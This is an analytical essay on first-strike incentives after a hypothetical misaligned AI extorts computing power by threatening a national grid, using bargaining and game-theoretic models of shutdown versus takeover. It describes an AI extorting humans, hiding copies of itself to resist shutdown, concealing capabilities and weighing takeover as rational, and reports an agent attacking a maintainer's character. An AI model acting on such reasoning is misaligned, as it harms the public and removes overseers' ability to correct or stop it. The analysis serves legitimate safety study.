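# First-Strike Incentives Between Humans and an AI After an Extortion Settlement

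## What would a settlement with an AI extortionist leave in place?

A first-strike incentive is a reason to attack an opponent before the opponent attacks. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s to analyze the United States and the Soviet Union, and some writers now apply it to conflict between humans and artificial intelligence. In the case considered here, a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, threatens critical infrastructure and gets something in return for leaving it alone. The settlement that ends the extortion need not disarm either side. Humans may still be able to disable the AI, and the AI may still be able to disable the humans' means of stopping it. The question is whether the two sides can leave each other alone under those conditions.

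As of late November 2026, there is no known public report of an AI extorting a concession on its own account, so nobody seems to have faced this question in practice. The closest case came early that year, when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published a post attacking his character. In his first account, carried by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent tried to bully its way into the software and calls the attempt "ineffectual". The agent's anonymous operator later denied ordering or reviewing the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026), Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted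 without instruction at 75%. Even if it did, it published the post immediately instead of threatening to, so Shambaugh had no chance to prevent publication by accepting the code.

Other cases look more like extortion, but humans would have received the money. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack of 2026, an AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries and left a note demanding Bitcoin, according to The Decoder's *Jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation*. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that a human operator still directed the attack. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* describes hackers who had an AI agent work out the ransom and advise on the negotiations. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts how OpenAI agents broke into the model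 repository Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. The scenario is therefore hypothetical, and any conclusion about it is conditional.

### A power grid and a promise

Suppose an AI has gained access to the control systems of a national power grid. It can black out large parts of the country and threatens to do so. Humans grant it computing resources and promise not to shut it down, and the AI promises to leave the grid alone.

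Both sides may prefer a settlement because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. In this model, two sides dispute a stock of resources, and fighting gives each a chance of winning whatever the fighting doesn't destroy. If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of the stock, each side can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original stock by fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4. Humans may well lose less by granting the AI computers than through a long blackout and a shutdown attempt that might fail.

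Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. A much weaker AI couldn't extort anything, and a vastly stronger one wouldn't need to bargain. People disagree about how long an AI would stay in that range. If it stayed only a few weeks, the settlement would be short-lived.

The day after the bargain, the AI can still get into the grid. This ability to cause the harm it has promised not to cause is the retained threat. A kidnapper can hand over a hostage, but the AI can't hand over its knowledge of a weak point in the same way, because it could keep a copy. The AI also has more computing power than it had a week earlier.

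Humans can still attempt a shutdown, which means disabling the AI and its copies. They own the buildings and the network links, and they can cut the electricity. But a shutdown has to reach every copy before the AI can respond. The settlement also gives humans time to secure the grid, which would reduce the retained threat without touching the AI. The settlement as described doesn't rule this out, though the AI might object. The AI could break the bargain through a takeover, which means removing the human ability to stop it. A blackout could be part of a takeover, but a blackout alone would leave humans able to hunt for the AI's machines and give them a much stronger reason to do it.

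Each side also knows less about the other than rival states usually do. Goldstein points out that nobody has a method for turning an AI's test score into its chance of winning a conflict, and that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The AI's developers can't read its plans from its internal workings. He expects some people to overestimate their chance of victory, perhaps putting it near certainty, because they have thought of AI systems as obedient tools. The AI, for its part, may have read an enormous amount about how people behave and still not know what a government decided last night about the data centres. Both sides do know that the AI was willing to make the threat and that humans were willing to concede.

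Goldstein argues that compromise is unusually difficult on two subjects, an AI's freedom to improve itself and the human off-switch, because a deal about either one changes the balance of power between the parties. The grid settlement involves both. More computers can make the AI more capable, and a promise not to use the off-switch weakens humans if they let the switch decay.

### Three ways the bargain can end

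The simplest way for the settlement to end is a greedy breach, where one side breaks it to gain something rather than out of fear. The AI might come back six months later and demand more computers. Or the engineers might finish securing the grid, and the humans, now risking much less, might switch the AI off and take their hardware back.

Preemption means attacking because one expects to be attacked soon, even if one would have preferred to keep the peace. If technicians rehearse an emergency power cut at a data centre where the AI runs, the first minute may look to the AI exactly like the start of a real shutdown, and if it waits to find out, it may lose the ability to respond. Humans could similarly mistake a storm that knocks out a few substations for an attack by the AI.

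In a preventive attack, one side strikes because it expects to be weaker later, even if it sees no sign of an imminent attack. Humans who watch the AI put its new computers to use may conclude that a shutdown would work this year but not next year. The AI may also have reason to attack soon, since its threat weakens with every vulnerability the engineers repair. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

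In practice the motives can overlap. Goldstein notes that a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike first, which is preemption in response to the other side's preventive reasoning. Distinguishing the motives still matters because a remedy for one can aggravate another. Heavier penalties discourage a greedy breach, but they require equipment that a nervous opponent watches for as a sign of attack. A hotline might avert a preemptive attack by letting one side explain that the power cut is only a rehearsal. It would do little against a preventive attack, because the attacker may already understand the other side correctly.

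### The same choices as a game

We can model these choices as a game in which each side either keeps the settlement or attacks. The humans attack by shutting the AI down, and the AI attacks by taking over. Goldstein's payoffs for the choice between limited and total war also work here. Higher numbers are better, and each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI keeps the settlement | AI attacks |
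|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the settlement** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Humans attack** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This table has two equilibria. If both sides are keeping the settlement, a side that switches to attack drops from 0.4 to 0.3. If both are attacking, a side that stops drops from 0.1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint and attack if it expects attack. The outcome therefore depends on what each side believes about the other. With these numbers, keeping the settlement is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it.

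If the payoff for attacking a side that keeps the settlement rises from 0.3 to 0.5, attacking becomes the best choice whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 0.5 instead of 0.4 if the other side keeps the settlement, and 0.1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 0.1 each, although both would prefer the 0.4 they would get from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because even a side that is certain of the other's good faith does better by attacking.

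The greedy breach fits the prisoner's dilemma, and preemption fits the assurance game. The preventive attack fits neither very well, because each game is played only once and so has no later date at which either side could be weaker.

An equilibrium can also be fragile. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of the idea of nuclear stability, compares a pencil balanced on its end with a round-bottomed dish. Both are in equilibrium, but a slight bump topples the pencil, while the dish wobbles and settles back. Strategists call a situation crisis-stable when neither side gains by attacking first, even if it fears attack. Mutual restraint in the table above is not crisis-stable, because a side that comes to expect an attack gets 0.1 by attacking and 0 by holding still. If attacking did not reduce the harm that side suffered, the 0.1 would fall to 0 and fear would no longer be a reason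 to strike. Nuclear planners pursued something like this by putting missiles in underground silos and on submarines, which gave each country a second-strike capability, the ability to inflict serious harm after absorbing the other side's attack.

However, protective measures can backfire. In a security dilemma, what one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe. Wilson's history contains an example. American planners feared that a surprise attack would catch their bombers on the ground, and by October 1957 Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, was putting up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. If warned of an attack, the bombers were to take off, fly to a set point, and continue to their targets only if they received a further order. When Power explained this to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether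 the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons in response.

In the grid example, spare copies could have the same effect as those bombers. An AI that hides copies of itself where humans can't find them is better protected against shutdown, but it also makes the humans' main safeguard less reliable. The humans can't easily tell whether the copies are insurance or preparation for a takeover.

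### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with nuclear powers rests on each side's ability to do grave harm and its fear of a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist and influential nuclear strategist, analysed that fear in a 1958 paper, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". As Wilson reconstructs the argument, Schelling thought neither superpower was likely to choose nuclear war, because the harm would far exceed any gain. But they might still end up in one without intending to, as each grew readier to attack because it suspected the other of doing the same.

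Even the original theory warrants some caution. Wilson argues that Schelling took his mathematics of stability from the models of national income he had built as a young economist, and that other strategists then used the idea to justify deployments they already favoured. On that account, stability began as a modelling choice rather than a finding from actual crises. That doesn't make the theory wrong, but it gives the theory less authority than its long use in nuclear policy might suggest.

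Copying is a further difficulty in applying this to AI. A missile is in one place at a time, whereas an AI may be able to put working copies of itself on many machines, so humans can't be sure what they would have to destroy. In an account in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh similarly says that the software behind current agents like MJ Rathbun is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central party can switch it off. Copying is probably less of a problem with an AI that needs a large data centre, because there are fewer places where it could run.

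An AI also has no territory. Nuclear deterrence relied on each country having cities that the other could threaten, but Goldstein observes that an AI may have no cities or civilians. Shorelines and borders have given human armies recognisable places to stop, and an AI may have nothing equivalent. Its data centres may be inside human cities, in which case a physical attack on the AI would also kill people.

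The settlement would also leave in place any dependence the AI has on humans, which has no real nuclear counterpart. An AI may need human-run power stations, human-made chips, and people to replace failed parts, whereas Soviet missiles didn't need American electricity. In the running example, the AI could be running on the grid it threatens, so a full blackout might disable it too, unless it had generators or copies elsewhere. While it depends on humans, they have more leverage than a nuclear rival would, and the AI would do itself more harm by carrying out the threat. Dependence also gives the AI a reason to get its own power supply and source of hardware as soon as it can. Humans who saw it doing so would have to guess whether it wanted protection in case they broke their promise or was preparing to break its own.

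## Why would either side doubt the other's promise?

A kidnapper may want to free his victim, but the victim could then go to the police. Both would be better off if the victim could promise to keep quiet and the kidnapper could believe him. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagines them searching desperately for such a promise without finding one. If the victim has done something he could be blackmailed over, he can confess it to give the kidnapper a secret to hold over him. If he hasn't, Schelling suggests, he might do such a thing in front of the kidnapper.

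Schelling argues that people need promises whenever a bargain leaves someone a reason to cheat and the other party doesn't control the last move. Businesses can usually rely on the courts to enforce their promises. Schelling points out that a company can borrow money because it has the "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but lets a lender hold it to its word.

In the grid settlement, each side is like the kidnapper's victim because it keeps the means to break its promise. Neither can take the other to court, and both promises must hold for as long as the settlement lasts.

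Some of their promises are also hard to check. Schelling's example is a man who sells his vote in a secret election. The buyer can't see the ballot, so he may have to pay according to who wins. Similarly, humans can see that the power is on, but not whether the AI is looking for a second way into the control systems. The AI can tell that it is still running, but probably not whether people are planning to shut it down.

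### Fearon's two explanations

The bargaining model that Goldstein applies to AI comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why two sides would fight if, as the model implies, some deal would leave both better off. The lack of a world government to prevent fighting isn't enough to explain it, because the two sides could still make the deal. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might fail to settle. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but thinks the parties can usually solve this by adding a payment or a concession on another issue.

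One of the two reasons for doubt is the commitment problem, which arises when a promise isn't binding and the side that made it would gain by breaking it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Because the town has no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. This would be true even if they understood each other perfectly, so more information wouldn't help.

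Fearon's historical example is closer to extortion. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit to demanding nothing more may have contributed to the war. The computers in the grid settlement could cause the same worry, since they might make the AI's next demand harder to refuse.

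Fearon's other reason is that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose that six months after the settlement the AI considers a second demand, which humans can accept or fight over. The AI has an even chance of winning a fight, which would do it damage equal to a tenth of the value of whatever is in dispute. It doesn't know how much damage the humans would suffer. That would also be a tenth if engineers have quietly secured most of the grid, and four tenths if they haven't. The AI thinks the two cases are equally likely.

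Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to well-prepared humans and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to badly prepared ones. Both would accept a demand for 0.6 of the stakes, which leaves them 0.4, but only the badly prepared would accept a demand for 0.9. The smaller demand gets the AI 0.6 for certain. The larger one gets it 0.9 half the time and a fight worth 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65. The AI therefore makes the larger demand, despite an even chance of a fight that would leave both sides with less than they could have had by agreeing.

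The AI would learn nothing from humans telling it that they are ready to fight, because badly prepared humans would say the same thing as well-prepared ones. Fearon proves a version of this for his own model, in which statements that don't themselves affect either side's payoffs change neither the demand nor the risk of war, unless the side making the demand chooses at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but the German secretary of state had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

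Humans could show the AI how they had secured the grid, but that might help it find whatever they had missed. Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how much its army had improved. Its leaders were willing to compromise, but telling the Russians how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

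The two problems can also combine. Take the payoffs from the previous section, and suppose humans don't know whether the AI would get 0.3 or 0.5 by attacking a side that kept the settlement. They think there is a 60% chance that it would get 0.5, in which case it would attack whatever humans did, and a 40% chance that it would get 0.3 and keep its promise. On average, humans get 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 by keeping the settlement and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 by attacking. They would therefore attack, even if the AI had meant to keep its promise.

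### What the threat reveals

Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between humans and AIs. He expects an AI to have an odd mixture of capabilities by human standards, which makes its strength even harder to judge. For example, biological weapons may not harm it, and it may make decisions in nanoseconds.

The extortion clears up a little of this uncertainty. If the AI proved its access by switching off a substation, humans learned more about its ability to disrupt a grid than they could have from a multiple-choice test. They also have much less reason to think of it as an obedient tool, a belief that Goldstein worries could make them overconfident. The AI probably doubted that it could take over, at least at the time, because an AI sure of a takeover would have had less need to bargain for computers. Similarly, the AI can infer from the humans' willingness to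 settle that they probably doubted they could shut it down.

However, the AI chose what to show. It had to reveal enough to make the threat believable, but it had good reason to hide everything else, since engineers can repair any weakness they know about. The substation demonstration therefore shows humans only the least the AI can do, and they still don't know whether it has one way into the grid or forty. If an AI never demonstrates anything, humans may start to suspect that they gave in to a bluff and be tempted to refuse the next demand. Goldstein thinks bluffing may matter more than usual in a conflict with an AI because its capabilities are so uncertain.

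Humans might also learn the wrong thing from the extortion. Fearon says that leaders in a crisis very often change their minds about how willing the other side is to fight, but he knows of no clear case where they took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that they themselves were less likely to win. If people reacted to an AI in the same way, they would think it more aggressive than they had supposed, but not much stronger. That would be bad for the settlement, because a shutdown would look both more necessary and easier than it is.

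Goldstein's point about opacity survives the test better, and I would expect the extortion to make it worse.

Before the threat, the AI's developers could point to its good behaviour in testing. The extortion shows that this record didn't predict what the AI would do in new circumstances, so several quiet months after the settlement aren't very reassuring either. An AI that is biding its time would leave the grid alone, just as one that means to keep its promise would. The AI has a similar reason to doubt a government's promise, since the ministers who make it may be sincere and then lose an election.

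Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Fearon's account assumes that two rational parties with the same information will reach the same estimate, so they could settle any disagreement about their strength by sharing their secrets, if they dared. If Goldstein is right, they could share all their secrets and still disagree about who would win.

Goldstein's remaining concern is a shortage of focal points, which are solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. For example, players who must all name the same positive number without conferring tend to choose 1. Shorelines are focal points for armies, and so is the line between nuclear and other weapons. Such limits work best if each side can respond to a violation in kind, and Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs are alike enough for that.

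The settlement creates one focal point, because everyone can tell whether the lights are on. The limit on the humans is much vaguer. Disabling every copy of the AI would obviously break the bargain, but it's less clear whether an hour's maintenance at a data centre would, or a repair to the weakness the AI has been relying on. And if the AI blacks out a town for ten minutes, humans have no equivalent target for retaliation. Goldstein mentions Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for hostile acts. Such a list might match each human city with a computing cluster. The grid settlement could use much smaller penalties, such as an hour's loss of computing for each minute of lost power, though the two sides would still have to agree on who caused an outage.

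### Do extortionists keep their promises?

Ransomware gangs regularly make promises like the AI's. They lock a victim's files, often steal copies, and then offer to unlock the files and delete the copies in return for payment. The victim soon finds out whether the files open, but it is much harder to check whether the gang has deleted the copies.

In February 2024, hackers knocked out Change Healthcare, which processed nearly 40% of American medical claims. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom in Bitcoin. When a member of Congress asked UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, whether he could say that the hackers had kept no copies of the stolen data, he replied, "I cannot affirmatively say that," according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*.

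After UnitedHealth paid a ransom to the gang ALPHV, a second group, RansomHub, demanded money for the same company's data. ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack* reports RansomHub's explanation that ALPHV had failed to share the ransom with its affiliate, the partner in the attack. *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* reports that RansomHub later put the data up for sale. If RansomHub's account is right, UnitedHealth paid people who couldn't guarantee what their partner would do. Humans bargaining with an AI might have the same problem if the copy they negotiated with didn't control the others.

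In December 2024, hackers stole the data of more than 60 million students and nine million teachers from PowerSchool, an education software company. The company paid and received a video that supposedly showed the data being deleted. In May 2025, The Record's *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts* attributed new extortion demands to the same hacker. PowerSchool believed this too but couldn't confirm it, according to Government Technology. In Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands*, the company says it knew when it paid that the hacker might not delete the data.

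We can't infer from these two cases how often gangs break their promises, because a gang that quietly deletes the data doesn't make the news. The evidence on LockBit, a large ransomware group, is better because it comes from the group's own computers. British police and their partners took over its systems in February 2024 and found data belonging to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. The agency later concluded in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment.

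The usual reply is that a gang has a business to protect. LockBit argued in its ransom notes that if it broke its word, "nobody will pay us in the future" (quoted in Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare*, 2024). A gang whose victims never got their files back would soon have trouble collecting ransoms, so it has a good reason to keep the part of its promise that victims can see.

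After an affiliate of the ransomware group LockBit attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, said it had provided the decryption tool for free, and announced that it had expelled the attacker. The hospital could tell whether it had the tool, but nobody outside LockBit could check the expulsion. The National Crime Agency later found that the attacker had remained an active affiliate, built 127 more attacks and taken part in 50 negotiations.

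A single AI with a single victim has less of a reputation to protect than a gang does. Schelling says that staking a reputation on a promise requires an "audience", and a gang has one in its future victims. The AI's audience might consist only of the people it has already extorted, but they could still be enough to discourage a second demand. If the AI came back for more computers, humans would learn that giving in doesn't bring peace, and might refuse to give in again. The AI would have to weigh the extra computers against all the later bargains it might lose.

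A takeover is different, because afterwards the AI might not need anyone's trust. Fearon similarly argues that repeated dealings can't keep the gunslingers honest, since the one who gets shot can't retaliate. Something similar may have happened with ALPHV (BlackCat), which shut down after the Change Healthcare payment. A gang that is about to close has little reason to protect its reputation. Concern for its reputation might therefore deter the AI from small, visible breaches of its promise but do almost nothing to prevent a takeover, the breach that humans fear most.

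### What is a promise made under threat worth?

The AI also has reason to doubt the humans' promise. In many legal systems, a contract signed under an unlawful threat is voidable, meaning that it stands unless the victim cancels it. The rule for treaties is stricter. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that a state obtains by threatening force in violation of the United Nations Charter is void. Nobody wrote these rules with an AI in mind, and an AI may not be able to make a contract at all. But the rules reflect a common view that people don't owe an extortionist what they promised him, and an AI trained on human writing would presumably know that.

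Being unable to make a binding promise has some advantages for potential victims. Schelling notes that the secret ballot is a nuisance to a voter who wants to sell his vote but protects one who might be coerced, because neither can prove how he voted. Similarly, an AI has less to gain by extorting a promise from humans if it knows they can't bind themselves to keep it. But if it makes the threat anyway, this inability makes the settlement harder to keep.

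The United States once disowned a concession while making it. North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968 and held its crew for eleven months. That December, Major General Gilbert Woodward signed a document that admitted spying and apologised for it. Before signing, he read out a statement denying its contents and explaining that he was signing only to free the crew. North Korea released them the same day.

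Repudiating the confession didn't wreck the bargain with North Korea, probably because North Korea mainly wanted the signed document and got it before releasing any prisoners. The AI could receive the computers at once, but a promise not to shut it down protects it only if humans continue to keep that promise. If an official announced while signing that the promise didn't count, the AI would have little reason to stop preparing for a shutdown.

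Even a sincere promise might not bind everyone who could act against the other side. A company that pays a ransom can't commit the police to leave the gang alone, and police went after LockBit even though some of its victims had paid. Some victims can't bargain at all. North Carolina's school superintendent said that state law prohibited his department from engaging with the PowerSchool hackers. An AI that had reached a settlement with one government would still have to worry about other governments, the courts, and the companies that own its data centres.

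Humans may also want to break the settlement to protect their reputation. Fearon observes that a state may choose a costly war over a concession if other states would take the concession as a sign of weakness, and that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A government that had conceded to one AI might worry that others would conclude extortion works, and attempt a shutdown partly to show that it doesn't.

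The AI would thus have to rely mainly on the humans' continuing interest in keeping their promise, and much of that interest comes from the AI's ability to black out the country. Humans would trust the settlement more if the AI gave up its access to the grid, but the AI would then lose one of its best reasons to expect them to keep their promise.

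## When is keeping the settlement the best choice for both sides?

If neither side can rely on the other's word, the settlement will last only while both do better by keeping it. Each side has to expect more from restraint than from striking first, which would mean a takeover by the AI or a shutdown by humans. Two formal models from 2026 that compare such payoffs both predict conflict between humans and a misaligned AI unless something changes the payoffs. A settlement might do so, but the change would have to be quite large.

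### A game in which attacking always pays

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a game in which humans and a misaligned AI can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, such as humans shutting down or retraining the AI. Attackers aim for a permanent result because a partial attack invites retaliation. If an AI killed only the executive who tried to switch it off, for example, a much larger group of humans would soon retaliate.

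With the humans' payoff first, the table looks like this:

| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI ignores them, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The AI has the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack, and each gets 1,000, a third of what it would have had in peace.

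Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. They assume that a successful attacker can use whatever the loser would have consumed, that every attack destroys something and two attacks destroy more than one, and that attacking is better than waiting to absorb an attack. Together, the two sides have 6,000 in peace, 5,000 if one attacks and 2,000 if both do.

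In this table, the victim of a one-sided attack loses 3,000. The attack destroys 1,000 of that, and the attacker keeps the other 2,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent leaves the attacker better off than peace only if the attack destroys less than the opponent's share, which is 3,000 here.

In the grid example, this test probably gives different results for the two sides. Humans who shut the AI down would recover the computers they conceded and end the threat, but they might have to live through a national blackout first. The AI already has those computers, and a takeover could give it all the others and possibly the power stations, so it may have far more to gain by attacking than humans do.

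Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, including the assurance game and chicken. In chicken, each side wants to attack an opponent who holds back but would rather give way than fight one who attacks. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many conflicts outside the law and is the hardest of these games to escape. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a sensible worst case for people designing laws, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a particular settlement. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make ordinary contracts. They don't think a contract not to attack would work, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

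### The temptation to attack a peaceful opponent

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the rivalry between states and between AI companies, uses the standard names for the four payoffs in such games. Each side gets the "reward" if both show restraint and the "punishment" if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets the "temptation" and the other gets the "sucker's payoff". In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, the reward is better than the punishment, which is better than the sucker's payoff. Peace is an equilibrium only if the temptation is no better than the reward. The assurance game meets this condition and the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, which is the only difference between them.

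The essay illustrates the assurance game with two nuclear powers. Both get 0 if neither fires. A country that fires first loses 2, because the other can still retaliate. A country that holds its fire while the other attacks loses 5, and each loses 4 if both fire. Neither country would attack a peaceful opponent, since losing 2 is worse than losing nothing. But a country that expects an attack would rather lose 4 than 5, so it would fire.

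In Salib and Goldstein's table, the temptation (the payoff for attacking while the other side keeps the peace) is 5,000, and the reward for mutual peace is 3,000. Lowering the payoff for attacking a little wouldn't make peace the better choice, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when Salib and Goldstein reduce the temptation to 3,999. If we read the 5,000 as the prize for a successful attack, and assume that a failed attacker gets nothing, the attacker would need a chance of success above 60% to do better than peace. An AI that put its chances at 50% would expect 2,500 from a surprise attack, so it would prefer the 3,000 from peace.

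Conceding more to the AI can't solve the problem in the original table, assuming the concession doesn't change what an attack would bring. Each side needs at least 5,000 to resist attacking, or 10,000 in all, and peace produces only 6,000. Humans could satisfy the AI by giving it another 2,000, but they would then have 1,000 left and an even better reason to attack. Under the same assumption, a division of the 6,000 can keep both sides peaceful only if the payoffs that tempt them to attack add up to 6,000 or less. If each side's attack has an even chance of success, those payoffs add up to 5,000, so any division that gives each side between 2,500 and 3,500 would work.

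A one-turn game is a poor model of a settlement, which both sides have to keep month after month. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) makes this objection to one-turn games between humans and advanced AI, and treats the relationship as something like an assurance game. It also lists reasons why current AI development doesn't support cooperation: developers can't see what their systems value, the systems have no reason to think that humans are looking after their welfare, and the systems can't respond when humans defect. An AI that can black out a country can respond, so the extortion removes the last of these obstacles, though by bad means.

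### Takeover as an investment

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) also accounts for time. Its model gives the AI a reward of 1 for every step, such as a day or a year, that it keeps running. The AI cares somewhat less about later rewards, and its patience, g, is the weight it gives to a reward one step away. If g is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

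As long as the AI leaves humans in control, there is a probability p in each step that they will shut it down, after which it earns nothing. The AI's chance of surviving one step is 1 − p, its chance of surviving two is (1 − p)², and so on. The value of restraint is the sum of all these uncertain and discounted rewards:

1 + g(1 − p) + g²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − g(1 − p)).

The AI can instead take over. It then pays a one-time cost C and misses the reward for the current step, but afterwards it earns 1 in every step with no risk of shutdown. Takeover is worth

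−C + g + g² + … = −C + g/(1 − g).

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. He also lets the AI choose only between attacking at once and never attacking, because nothing in the model makes a later takeover easier.

With g at 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1% per step, restraint is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C. The AI should therefore attack if C is less than 48.75, or almost fifty steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with g = 0.9, should attack only if C is less than about 3.74, even with a shutdown risk of 10% per step. An AI with g = 0.5 and an even chance of shutdown at every step wouldn't take over even if C were zero, because it would lose an immediate reward to protect later ones that it hardly cares about.

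Alignment enters the model only through C, the AI's takeover cost. An aligned AI counts harm to humans as a loss, so Saklakov gives it an enormous or infinite C. He notes that strict outside controls could also make takeover unattractive. In the formulas, an AI that would hate to hurt anyone is the same as one that expects to lose most of its hardware in the attempt. A settlement with a misaligned AI depends on the AI expecting losses of this second kind.

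Saklakov then adds a human player who can trust the AI or try to shut it down first. He assumes both players are rational and know each other's incentives. His main theorem is that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if takeover is worth at least as much to the AI as restraint. An AI that gains by attacking will attack a trusting human, and a human who knows this will attempt a shutdown. If takeover is worth less than restraint, the AI has no reason to attack a human who trusts it, and the human has no reason to shut it down and lose whatever benefits it provides. Peace can then be an equilibrium, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

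The theorem slightly overstates its result when the two values are exactly equal. Neither player would then gain by being the only one to abandon peace, so peace is still an equilibrium by the usual definition, though not a very safe one, because the AI would lose nothing by attacking. This is a minor issue because an exact tie is very unlikely.

### What a believed promise does to the theorem

A bigger problem is that Saklakov keeps p, the monthly risk of shutdown, fixed while letting humans choose between trust and shutdown. In fact, p depends mostly on that choice. If humans have really decided to trust the AI, there isn't a 1% chance every month that they will switch it off anyway.

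If p is 0, restraint is worth 1/(1 − g) and takeover is worth g/(1 − g) − C, so restraint is better by exactly 1 + C. By taking over, the AI would give up one step's reward and lose a further C to prevent a shutdown that was never going to happen, so even an unaligned AI would prefer restraint. A promise of no shutdown, if the AI fully believes it, can therefore support peace in Saklakov's own model.

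He doesn't consider this case, because he defines the misaligned situation as one in which p is above 0 and derives his thresholds under the same condition. He notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack effectively faces a higher p. By the same reasoning, an AI that expects humans to keep their word effectively faces a lower p.

But the AI has to believe them almost completely. Saklakov proves that for any shutdown risk above zero, a sufficiently patient AI will take over. He doesn't calculate how much risk a given AI would tolerate, but we can find the limit by setting his values for takeover and restraint equal. If g is 0.99 and takeover costs 1, takeover is worth 98. Restraint is worth the same when p is about 0.0002, or roughly one chance in 4,850 per step. The table gives the same calculation for higher costs and converts the results to yearly risks, assuming each step is a month.

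| Cost of takeover (C) | Highest tolerable shutdown risk per step | Same risk over a year of monthly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 1.05% | 12% |

If the AI would lose only one month's reward by taking over, keeping the settlement is its best choice only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown in the coming year is no more than about one in 400. An elected government seems unlikely to inspire that much confidence. If the AI would lose fifty months' reward, it could accept a risk of about one in eight, which seems much more achievable.

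The settlement is harder to sustain when the AI is more patient. As long as a takeover uses up little of the total value of the AI's future, the highest tolerable risk is roughly (1 + C)(1 − g)². When C is 1, raising g from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore cuts the limit to about a hundredth. In this model the AI loses nothing by breaking the agreement, because the takeover always works. Patience therefore lacks the benefit people often expect from it in long-term agreements, which is that a patient partner has more to lose if the agreement breaks down.

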